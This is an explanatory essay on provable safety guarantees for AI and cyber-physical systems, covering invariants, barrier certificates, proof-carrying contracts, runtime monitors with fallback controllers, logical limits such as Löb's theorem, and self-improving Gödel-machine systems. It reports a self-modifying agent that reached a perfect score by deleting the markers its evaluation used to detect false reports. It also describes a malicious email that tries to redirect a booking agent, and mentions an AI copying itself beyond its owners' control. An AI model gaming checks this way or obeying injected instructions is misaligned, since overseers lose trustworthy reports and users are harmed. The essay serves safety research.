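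## Keeping a guarantee over long runs and many components

An AI agent that runs a warehouse or buys supplies for a company may take millions of steps, so a guarantee for the first few is of little use. If the world model has a small chance of being wrong at every step, the risk accumulates until the guarantee is nearly worthless. Engineers can avoid much of this accumulation by proving that each safe step leads to a state where the next step is also safe. This works well when people can state exactly what must stay true and the system has a safe fallback.

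### How small doubts add up

Suppose a verifier has proved that, according to its world model, a warehouse robot will not hit anyone in its next n steps. Suppose also that if the model has been right so far, the probability that it is wrong at the next step is at most ε. Then the probability that it is right at all n steps is at least (1 − ε)^n. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the proved property should hold in the real world with at least that probability.

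| Chance of a model error per step | Steps | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,000,000 | 99% |

At one step per second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours.

These figures are lower bounds, and the real robot may do better. It might misjudge the position of a shelf and still hit nobody. Errors may also cluster, so a model that is wrong only about wet floors could make thousands of errors in one day and none for the rest of the year. But ε can grow if conditions drift, which Dalrymple and colleagues expect over long periods, partly because powerful AI will create new situations.

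It is also hard to show that ε is small enough. Engineers would need about 300 million error-free steps to establish by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that ε is below one in a hundred million. That is 300 times the length of the million-step run they want to guarantee.

Redundancy is an easier way to reduce failures. If a camera system and a radar system each miss a person once in 10,000 steps, and their failures are independent, both miss the person only once in 100 million steps. But a power cut or a mistake in a shared map could disable both at once, and multiplying the two rates would then understate the risk.

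### Conditions that do not wear out

In the earlier example of a tank of liquid, the range of possible temperatures widened every minute because nothing in the model pulled the temperature back. Suppose the engineers now add a cooling system and can show that

```
T(next) ≤ 0.9 × T + 6
```

where T is the temperature now and T(next) is the temperature a minute later. If the tank starts at or below 60 degrees, then after a minute it is at most 0.9 × 60 + 6 = 60 degrees, and the same calculation applies to every later minute. "At most 60 degrees" is an invariant, like the condition in the proof about binary search. The number of steps appears nowhere in the argument, so the guarantee is as good after ten years as after ten minutes.

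An invariant stops uncertainty from building up in the calculation, but confidence still decays over time if equipment failure can break the rule. If the cooling pump has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking in any minute, the engineers can be only 37 per cent sure that the rule will hold for 10,000 minutes, or about a week.

A safety margin helps if failures are brief. Suppose the temperature rises by 3 degrees in any minute without cooling, and the tank is safe below 75. Getting from 60 to 75 takes five minutes in a row without cooling, and after a shorter failure the cooling brings the temperature back towards 60. Five failures in a row would be very unlikely if failures in different minutes were independent, but a broken pump usually stays broken until someone repairs it.

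We can also prove how fast the tank recovers. Let V be the number of degrees above 60. The cooling rule implies that V shrinks by at least a tenth every minute, so a tank that starts at 100 degrees is below 74 after ten minutes. Engineers call a quantity like V, which keeps falling until the system reaches its target, a Lyapunov function.

### Learning the right condition

The invariant is easy to guess for a tank. It is harder for a car driving towards a wall, because "the car has not hit the wall" is true at the start but may not stay true. A car 10 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second has not crashed yet, but it will. The invariant has to exclude states where a crash is unavoidable, as well as the crash itself.

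A barrier certificate does this by giving every state a score, with a threshold that satisfies three conditions:

1. Every starting state scores at or below the threshold.
2. Every unsafe state scores above it.
3. From any state at or below the threshold, every possible next state is also at or below it.

For the car, the score could be its stopping distance minus its distance from the wall, with a threshold just below zero. If the brakes slow the car by 4 metres per second every second, it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. At that speed, 10 metres from the wall, its score is 40, far above the threshold. Condition 3 holds only if something makes the car brake in time.

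A system that moves in discrete steps is safe exactly when it has a barrier certificate, a standard theorem restated in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026). Every safe system therefore has a certificate, and the difficulty is finding it. Researchers now train neural networks to serve as certificates and use a verifier to check that they meet the conditions. Ammann considers these learned certificates promising for power grids and other systems where nobody could write one by hand.

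Checking may be easier than searching, but *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that the computation needed for both grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If a verifier divides the range of each variable into ten parts, three variables give 1,000 boxes to check and twenty give 10^20. The paper therefore proposes a monitor that checks the certificate's conditions only around the path the system takes, and gives a warning before one fails. This takes much less computation, but the warning may come when the system is already in use.

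Many published examples are therefore small. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a verified controller for a system with three state variables, in which an iron ball is kept floating at a set height. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a faster method that trains on whole sets of states instead of single points. If the training converges, the certificate is valid without a separate check.

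Alavi and colleagues certified far larger systems, including a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The competing methods they tried either failed to converge or ran out of memory. Their method works on monotone systems, in which raising any variable now never lowers any variable later. For example, adding cars to one road never reduces the number of cars on another road later.

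For example, suppose 1,000 rooms form a ring, and heat spreads from each room to the next. After a minute, each room's temperature will be 0.8 times its current temperature, plus 0.1 times that of the room before it in the ring, plus 6. If every room is at 60 degrees, they all stay at 60, since 48 + 6 + 6 = 60. A warmer room never makes any room cooler later, so this one calculation shows that rooms starting at any combination of temperatures at or below 60 will stay at or below 60. Without monotonicity, trying every combination of just two temperatures per room would take 2^1000 calculations. Under some further assumptions, the number of simulator runs that Alavi and colleagues need grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

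Thermostats can break this pattern. If strong cooling switches on at 55 degrees, a room at 56 may soon be colder than one at 54. The method also works only if every state with higher values than an unsafe state is unsafe too. This is true for a rule against overcrowded roads, but not for a rule that a room must be neither too hot nor too cold. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But this typically means tracking an upper and a lower limit for each variable, and these limits can be as loose as those of interval propagation.

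The method combines monotonicity with simulator runs, so it does not need the system's equations. But engineers have to know in advance that the system is monotone, for example from physical laws, and the certificate is only as accurate as the simulator.

### A proof with every tool call

Invariants can apply to the records of an AI agent that books hotels, as well as to physical quantities such as temperature. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses this idea. The people who hire an agent and the company that provides it agree on clauses that must hold at every moment. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call will keep the clauses true, whatever response comes back. A gatekeeper called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

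In their example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a family's trip. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. Without a rating, no valid proof exists, so the Airlock blocks the booking. Later, a malicious email instructs the agent to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock blocks that too. Neither block depends on identifying the commission as a bribe or the email as an attack.

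The argument for long runs is the same as for the tank. The Airlock activates the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every call it permits keeps them satisfied from start to finish. The clauses therefore hold for as long as the contract runs, however many calls the agent makes and whatever its goal. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the framework in Lean.

This partly deals with the worry that a series of acceptable commands may together do something nobody would have approved. Seven bookings at 300 euros each would be fine individually but cost 2,100 euros in total. The agent can prove that each of the first six keeps the total within the budget, but it can't prove this for the seventh. This works only because someone thought to limit the total. If the contract had no clause about the passport, the agent could send it to anyone.

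The clauses also apply to the Airlock's records rather than to the family's actual money. If a hotel charges a fee that nobody recorded, the family can exceed its real budget while the recorded total stays below 2,000 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues list the accuracy of the records among the assumptions that someone has to justify and take responsibility for. If each payment had a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a fee, the guarantee about the real money would weaken as the number of payments grew, as it did for the robot. The guarantee about hotel ratings is weaker still, because the ratings come from a language model that both sides chose in advance, and the contract treats its verdict as true.

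### Parts that rely on each other's promises

Large systems have too many parts to verify all at once. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that each part behaves correctly if the parts it interacts with meet certain conditions, and then check that those parts do meet them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies this to language-model agents. For example, an agent might guarantee that it issues refunds only within the authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid information about the limit.

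In the ring of rooms, each room stays at or below 60 degrees provided the next room does, and following the ring leads back to the first room. The reasoning holds because each room's temperature depends only on its neighbour's temperature a minute earlier. If all the rooms start at or below 60, they are all at or below 60 after one minute, then after two, and so on. Without this order in time, the reasoning would be circular and could fail. For example, if two people each promise to tell the truth if the other does, they can both lie without breaking their promises.

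Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) show in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* why such promises can also improve performance. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If neither knows what the other will do, each has to choose 0 to guarantee safety. But if agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1, which may give the team a higher reward.

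The method certifies all the promises together. It starts with the set of states in which nobody has broken a promise and repeatedly removes those from which the agents cannot be sure of staying in the set. If the starting state remains in the set, the agents can act independently within their permitted choices and still satisfy the shared safety rule. In one test, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner must always be able to get back, which is guaranteed only if the others promise not to step off. In three of the six test environments, no set of limits could guarantee the chosen safety rule without taking such promises into account.

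This requires a finite model of the environment small enough to search, and the agents' promises in the experiments were very simple. Ciliberto and colleagues instead combine proofs about separate tools, such as one for payments and one for bookings. The proofs remain valid together if neither tool causes changes that the other's proof excludes. A record that a hotel "confirmed the room" remains true after a later cancellation, but a record that "the room is reserved" may become false even if nobody has edited it. Their theorem covers tools with separate resources, and they suggest other techniques for shared ones. So far, they have developed the framework only for one agent under one contract.

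Learned components add another difficulty, because they may have no written specification. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as compositional verification without compositional specifications, and point to work by Seshia and others on inferring suitable specifications automatically. It still has to be proved that the network satisfies the inferred specification, which can be as hard as proving any other property of a trained network.

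### When two safe agents become dangerous together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its theorem states that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their combination is not. Suppose one AI agent can read a hospital's patient records but cannot send anything outside, while another can send email but cannot read the records. Together they can leak a record, though neither could do so alone.

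Spera models a system as a list of capabilities and rules. Each rule makes a new capability available when the system has a certain group of others. To find everything a system can do, a program applies the rules until nothing new appears. The system is safe if nothing on the final list is forbidden. The proof needs only three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, and one rule, that u1 and u2 together give f. If f is forbidden, a system with only u1 or only u2 is safe, but a system with both is not.

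The theorem is correct, and it is a good reason not to approve agents one by one and then let them work together freely. But it doesn't show that engineers can never build a safe whole from separate proofs. "Cannot leak a record on its own" is too weak a guarantee, because it doesn't cover what the agent might do for others. If the first agent provably never passes a record to another agent, adding the second agent no longer creates this leak. In the example from Adalat and colleagues, two choices are likewise dangerous only together, and a guarantee makes the combination safe.

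Spera goes too far in writing that validating components individually and then combining them never gives a formal guarantee for the whole. The ring of rooms is a counterexample, because each part's proof includes the assumptions it makes about its neighbour. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known for decades that combined capabilities can be dangerous, and distinguishes the new framework from assume-guarantee reasoning, which checks a fixed combination against a property chosen in advance. Spera is more concerned with agents that keep acquiring tools, because earlier guarantees may not cover the new capabilities.

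The paper also proposes a remedy, checking the combined system. Working out everything a given group of agents can do takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list. One can also list all the minimal dangerous combinations in advance and compare each new group with that list, although compiling it can be very slow. Both methods require someone to know the rules, so if nobody has realised that two tools together allow a leak, the pair will pass the check.

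The paper reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks involved at least one step that needed several capabilities together. The figure does not measure how many tasks were unsafe, because harmless tasks such as booking a trip also need several capabilities at once. For one of the benchmarks, an automatic rule identified these steps, and the planned comparison with independently labelled data had not yet taken place.

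### Switching to a backup in time

Andrew Dickson expected that people could at best obtain guarantees for short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that short guarantees can be enough if the system has a reliable backup. In this design, an unverified advanced controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simpler, more cautious controller while that backup can still bring the system to safety.

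The car in the earlier example needs 50 metres to stop. It is now 80 metres from the wall, and the advanced controller keeps driving at 20 metres per second. After one more second the car will be 60 metres away, which is still enough to stop, but after two it would be 40 metres away, which is too close. The monitor therefore lets the advanced controller drive for one more second and then hands over to the backup, which stops the car 10 metres from the wall. Ammann describes checks that look at least two steps ahead in this way, so that the switch happens before recovery becomes impossible.

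Each check covers only two seconds, but the guarantee lasts as long as the car keeps driving because the monitor blocks any step by the advanced controller that would leave the backup unable to stop the car. "The backup can still stop the car" is therefore an invariant. It holds without any prediction of the advanced controller's later behavior, so that controller could be a neural network with billions of parameters, or even one that chooses its actions to cause a crash.

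The backup can also have a more modest goal than the main system. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example, the main system must obey a full set of traffic rules in the conditions it was designed for. Outside those conditions, the backup has to meet only a smaller set of core safety requirements, and its world model makes weaker assumptions. They also suggest deploying an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or enter a safe mode. This shortens the proof, but the new verification has to finish before the time runs out.

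But the backup's own assumptions can fail. If rain halves the car's braking, its stopping distance is 100 metres, and a car 60 metres from the wall can no longer stop in time. A monitor that measures tyre grip could catch this if it does so early enough. Switching between controllers doesn't help if both rely on the same faulty camera.

The design doesn't work without a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. It can still use this design if the monitor ensures it always has enough fuel to reach one. For a surgical robot, stopping mid-operation may be as dangerous as continuing, so the backup has to be able to finish the procedure or hand it over to a surgeon.

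Some single actions cannot be undone. If an agent emails a patient's records to a stranger, switching to a cautious backup controller afterwards will not retrieve them. The monitor would have to detect the danger before the agent sends the message, which requires the kind of specification that the backup was supposed to make unnecessary. The same is true of an AI that copies itself to computers its owners do not control, or talks someone into doing something harmful.

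### Every case or an acceptable rate

The methods above mostly aim to rule out every failure that the model allows. He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that this is impractical for robots and vehicles in complicated surroundings. The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of variables, and methods that cover them all tend to make the machine too cautious. They propose proving instead that the overall failure rate is below a stated limit, then lowering that limit step by step.

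They mention limits of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft and one in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. For self-driving cars, they cite a survey in which half of respondents would accept a crash rate of 5 in 10 million relative to the population. Even within these limits, the chance of a failure grows over long runs. A robot at its limit has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in 10,000 items, which is acceptable if the failure is a dropped parcel but not if it is a crushed hand. Aircraft at their limit have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in 100 million flight hours.

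Proving such a low rate is also difficult because serious failures are so rare that almost all the available data shows nothing going wrong. Testing alone would take about three billion failure-free flight hours to support the aircraft limit with 95 per cent confidence. Simulations can concentrate on dangerous situations, but the result then depends on how well they represent the real world and how often each situation occurs there. He and colleagues propose a research plan rather than a finished method, and they accept this as one of the main problems to solve.

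Using a failure rate also means assuming that situations arise with some regularity. That is reasonable for weather and ordinary traffic, but not for an attacker who searches for the one input in a billion that makes the system fail and then uses it every time. He and his colleagues would therefore assume the worst reasonable behaviour from people who try to defeat the safety measures, and use probabilities for the rest. For a delivery robot, this could mean a proof that its software never accepts an unauthorised command and a statistical limit on how often its sensors miss a pedestrian.

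## Limits from logic, and systems that modify themselves

Theorems by Alan Turing, Henry Rice and Kurt Gödel set real limits on proof, but mainly for procedures that would have to work for every possible program. Some critics cite these theorems to argue that logic rules out provably safe AI, but someone who wants to prove one particular program safe can often avoid the limits. They are harder to avoid when an AI rewrites itself, because it may have to show in advance that its successor's reasoning is sound. Since 2025, researchers building self-improving systems have given up on proof for the more practical reason that nobody could prove a typical change would be an improvement.

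### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose someone sells a program H that reads the code of any other program and always answers correctly whether it "stops" or "runs for ever". An argument that goes back to Turing's work in 1936 shows that H cannot exist. If it did, a customer could use it to write this program:

```
program Contrary:
    if H(Contrary) = "stops":   loop for ever
    otherwise:                  stop
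```

A program can obtain a copy of its own code by a standard trick, so the first line is valid. Contrary runs for ever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever", so H is wrong in both cases.

In 1953, Rice extended this limit to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose the DNA company had a checker that could determine whether any given program ever prints a listed sequence. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q, throws away its output and then prints a listed sequence. The new program prints the sequence if and only if Q stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

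These theorems rule out a single procedure that always gives an answer, is always right and covers every program. They still allow a proof about one program, such as the proof that binary search stops, and a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". The company can insist on programs designed for verification and reject any without a proof.

The halting problem often doesn't arise for a trained network, because a single pass always ends. Verifying a ReLU network over a range of inputs may take very long but is possible in principle. But an agent that runs a language model in a loop with unlimited storage can carry out any computation, so no checker can decide how all such agents will behave. People may still be able to prove things about a particular agent.

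*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to automated gates that decide whether an AI system should adopt an update. Its counterpart to Contrary is an update that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Any gate that always reaches a decision must therefore accept some update that isn't an improvement or reject one that is. A gate that makes random choices also can't be right at least two-thirds of the time on every update. Moser and colleagues checked their main theorems in Lean.

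This is less of a problem for safety than it sounds, because a gate that rejects such an update misses an improvement but lets nothing harmful through.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title, which they define strictly:

- An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
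- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate, whether because of a proof, tests or anything else.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it can solve every task for which a human has a provably correct solution.

An earlier version of the paper used "safety" to mean accuracy and "artificial general intelligence" to mean human-level reasoning, so the theorem seemed to show that safe general AI was impossible.

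The proof uses a program like Contrary, with the AI system A in place of H. If A outputs "stops", the program loops for ever, and if A outputs "runs for ever", the program stops, so both answers are false. An accurate A must therefore output "don't know", in which case the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can conclude from this argument that the program stops. They have solved a task that A cannot solve, so A does not have human-level reasoning.

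That version assumes that A always finishes, but Panigrahy and Sharan also prove the theorem without this assumption. They extend it to other questions, including whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. Time limits don't remove the difficulty. For any number of steps T, they construct a program with a short proof that it does not stop within T steps, but an accurate A has to answer "don't know" unless A itself runs for almost T steps. The difficulty also remains if A can give probabilities that may be off by up to 0.25, because A still has to abstain on some program that stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

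The theorem is correct, but its importance for safety depends heavily on the definitions. An AI can meet the definition of accuracy while giving flawless instructions for making nerve gas, but it fails the definition if it makes one harmless arithmetic mistake in a billion answers. Nobody is hurt when A answers "don't know" about a program written to trip it up.

The human advantage is also small. The human's proof assumes that A is accurate, and A could also prove that if A is accurate, the program stops. A person can be in the same position as A. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will stop, and loops forever only if she says yes. If Alice never makes false claims, she cannot say yes, even though everyone who trusts her can see that the program will stop. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is generally superior, and they accept that an accurate, trusted system could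 still solve a vast number of useful problems.

One could train a new system to handle the awkward program, but the same construction then produces another program that defeats the new system. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a related argument about systems that change themselves, concluding that people can check a general AI at one fixed moment but that no algorithm can extend the check to the AI's later changes to itself. This conclusion applies to systems that may rewrite themselves without restriction. It leaves open the case of a system that may make only changes it has proved to be good.

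### A machine that proves before it rewrites

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the change is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what the designers assume about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect in the rest of its life. The searcher generates possible rewrites and proofs until it finds a proof of a statement of this form:

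```
utility of switching to the new code now
    > utility of keeping the old code and searching further
```

The second line accounts for every better rewrite that the old code might find later, so the machine doesn't make the first small improvement it finds if waiting would be more valuable. This is why Schmidhuber calls its changes globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function.

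Some of these proofs could be easy. If a rewrite makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes hardly any time to install, the machine can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of making it or not. But the machine has to ignore any change that it cannot prove worthwhile, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments it will never find such a proof. This did not worry him, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong, since engineers adopt most improvements because they worked in tests.

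A proof that a change is useful also doesn't show that the change is safe. If the utility function of the DNA company's software counted only sales, the software might correctly prove that it should delete the screening program.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to use proofs to keep an AI's goals intact. He expected an advanced AI to rewrite itself many times. Because small chances of error add up with each rewrite, he and others argued that each change would need to be almost certain to preserve the goals, and that ordinary testing could not provide this much confidence. Proofs might, because they all rely on the same axioms, checker and hardware. If those are sound, the risk of error does not grow with the number of proofs.

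The argument holds if the chain is that long. But an AI that can't be confident enough in its changes could make fewer of them, though it might then fall behind less cautious rivals.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor's proofs

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical problem with this plan in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves building successors similar to itself. The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

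Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. T can therefore prove the quoted statement only if it can prove P itself. This is surprising because the quoted statement seems to express only harmless confidence in T.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which establishes that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Adding "P is false" to T as an axiom gives an enlarged system that can prove that T does not prove P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because a contradiction in the enlarged system would give T a proof of P. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so T proves P.

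Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in T that it is safe. The agent is considering building a more capable successor that follows the same rule.

1. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. To conclude that b really will be safe, the agent needs the principle "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
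3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle only for actions that it already proves safe.
4. If T proved the principle for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the unsafe ones.

The agent could still approve the successor by proving in advance that each action the successor might take is safe. But people want a more capable successor largely because it will find good actions the first agent could not foresee.

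Some self-modifications avoid the problem. If the agent only replaces a subroutine with a faster one, it can prove that the new version always gives the same output as the old one. It doesn't need to trust T's proofs in general to do this.

### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

The simplest solution is to give the successor a weaker formal system. An agent whose system contains T and an extra axiom that whatever T proves is true can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can approve only agents with still weaker systems. A chain of 1,000 generations would need about 1,000 such axioms at the start, and each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods that avoid this decline, but wrote that they had only partially addressed the underlying puzzles.

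Another approach depends on the agent's environment. Earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein had shown that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic properties of their environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) showed that causal graphs (diagrams of what influences what) with a specific structure are one such environment. In the real world, someone would also have to justify the assumption that the agent's environment has these properties.

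An agent could also reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to such agents. Armstrong had not shown that they would approve their successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. However, high confidence at each step is weaker than proof, so the doubts Yudkowsky wanted to eliminate can build up again.

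The most practical solution is probably to keep a small part of the system fixed. The AI may change everything except the proof checker and the specification, and each successor has to give the checker a proof that it meets the specification before it acts. Nobody has to prove in advance that the successor's future proofs will be correct. People do have to trust T, the formal theory the proofs rely on, as mathematicians do when they rely on a theorem. In a comment on *seeking collaborators*, a post about Demski's research, a reader suggests that assuming a "fixed meta level" like this might make it easier to show that a very powerful AI will have desirable properties. The drawbacks are that the AI can never improve the fixed part by itself and that the proofs cover only what the specification mentions.

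### Replacing proof with benchmarks

The best-known descendant of the Gödel machine does without proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A new testing tool might seem certain to help a coding agent, for example, but its effect depends on the training of the underlying language model and on the task. The same tool may even confuse the agent. They therefore try each change and measure what happens:

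1. The archive starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files.
2. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
3. The parent examines the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

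After 80 rounds, the system solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real Python projects, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The system had added more precise editing tools to its own code, and a procedure for making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

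These improvements carried over to another benchmark and another model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

The best agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A rule requiring each new agent to outscore its parent would have rejected both. Versions of the system without the archive, or with a fixed agent making the changes, did worse.

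The self-modification was limited because the language model stayed frozen and the agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

Benchmarks are a much weaker safeguard than proofs, because a system can raise its score without improving in the way people want. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the Darwin Gödel Machine try to reduce a model's false reports of tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect them.

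Even a score obtained without cheating may measure the wrong thing. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found a mismatch between a coding agent's benchmark performance and its potential for further self-improvement. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), their system guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants, as an approximation to the original Gödel machine.

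If the gate runs a limited number of candidates for a fixed time each, it can reliably find one with a better test score whenever there is one. But Moser and colleagues prove by construction that every update in a chain can raise the test score while lowering the true score. Suppose people test a trading program on one simulated month. Each new version could earn more in that month by taking out larger loans that fall due later. The gate would accept every version, and each would bring the company closer to bankruptcy.

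### Restoring a statistical guarantee

Researchers have since tried to recover part of the Gödel machine's guarantee. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the required proof of improvement with a statistical test that limits the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement.

The limit covers the whole run rather than each test. If a system tests thousands of useless changes and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, some will almost certainly get through. Wu and colleagues therefore divide a total allowed error probability, δ, among the tests. One of their schemes allots δ/(k(k + 1)) to the kth test. With δ at 5 per cent, a useless change has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing the first test, 0.83 per cent for the second and 0.045 per cent for the tenth. However many tests there are, these limits never add up to more than 5 per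 cent, so the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run is also at most 5 per cent.

In one experiment, the system repeatedly adjusted a method for calculating integrals to solve as many of 36 problems as possible. The researchers knew the true quality of every setting, so they could count mistakes over 2,000 runs.

| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with at least one mistake | Problems solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
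|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Quick check, then a 5% test each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Quick check, then a test within the total budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Proper testing clearly helped here, though it took almost nine times the resources. The total budget was no better than ordinary tests. In simulations with noisier results, the total budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from between 3 and 4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that made no difference, and the systems ended up performing worse because the stricter tests also rejected useful changes.

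Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier with a budget for two changes. The first lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and trained the network further. In 25,000 comparisons, the new network alone was right 3,941 times and the old one alone 954 times, so the system adopted the change. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent. The next candidate had looked slightly better during development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system rejected it. This shows that the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are little evidence of how it would perform over long runs.

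Maintaining the guarantee makes improvements harder to recognise over time. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, an ordinary 5 per cent test has a 29 per cent chance of recognising a modest improvement, but with the same amount of data, a test as strict as the tenth has a chance of less than 5 per cent. They also prove that, if the evidence available for each test is limited in a certain way, the system can be expected to accept only a finite number of changes, even if it runs for ever.

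*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for the gate that accepts or rejects each change. The chances of accepting a harmful change, added up over all steps, must remain finite. The chances of accepting a good change must add up to infinity, or the system eventually stops improving. A gate can meet the first condition by becoming stricter at every step, but it may then reject so many good changes that it fails the second. The paper works out when a gate can meet both.

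Tests also become less informative if a system can enlarge itself without limit, because a learner that is flexible enough can fit any set of examples by accident. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that a standard type of learning guarantee still holds after self-modification only if there is a limit on the capacity the system can reach. It therefore recommends accepting a change only if the change improves results on separate data by some margin and keeps the system's capacity below a cap.

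All these guarantees are about a chosen score. Wu and colleagues point out that theirs does not limit the risk of a catastrophe and fails to hold if conditions change in ways the tests don't cover. It also requires the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget to be out of the system's reach.

Robotics researchers have arrived at similar rules. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that no component that can change should both propose a change and judge it. In one system it reviews, a saved verifier was wrong about 91 per cent of the later attempts it passed. The review also notes that restoring an earlier version of a robot's software does not undo physical damage, so limits on trials have to be set before the trials begin. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a system whose developers fixed every safety condition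 before the runs it would be used to judge.

### Whether logic or cost has mattered more

So far, the practical difficulty of proof has mattered much more than Löb's theorem. None of these systems relied on proofs enough for the theorem to limit them. Zhang and colleagues gave up on proof because nobody can derive from axioms how a language model will perform with a new tool. That derivation would be just as hard if an agent could trust its successor's proofs completely.

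Proofs about software have become much easier to produce since the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared, so they could return for some kinds of self-modification. An agent that speeds up its own file search could prove that the new version finds the same files. It could also prove that a change leaves its access permissions untouched. But it could not prove that a new way of planning will make it write better programs, because that would still require a formal definition of a better program and a model of how the network will respond to the new instructions.

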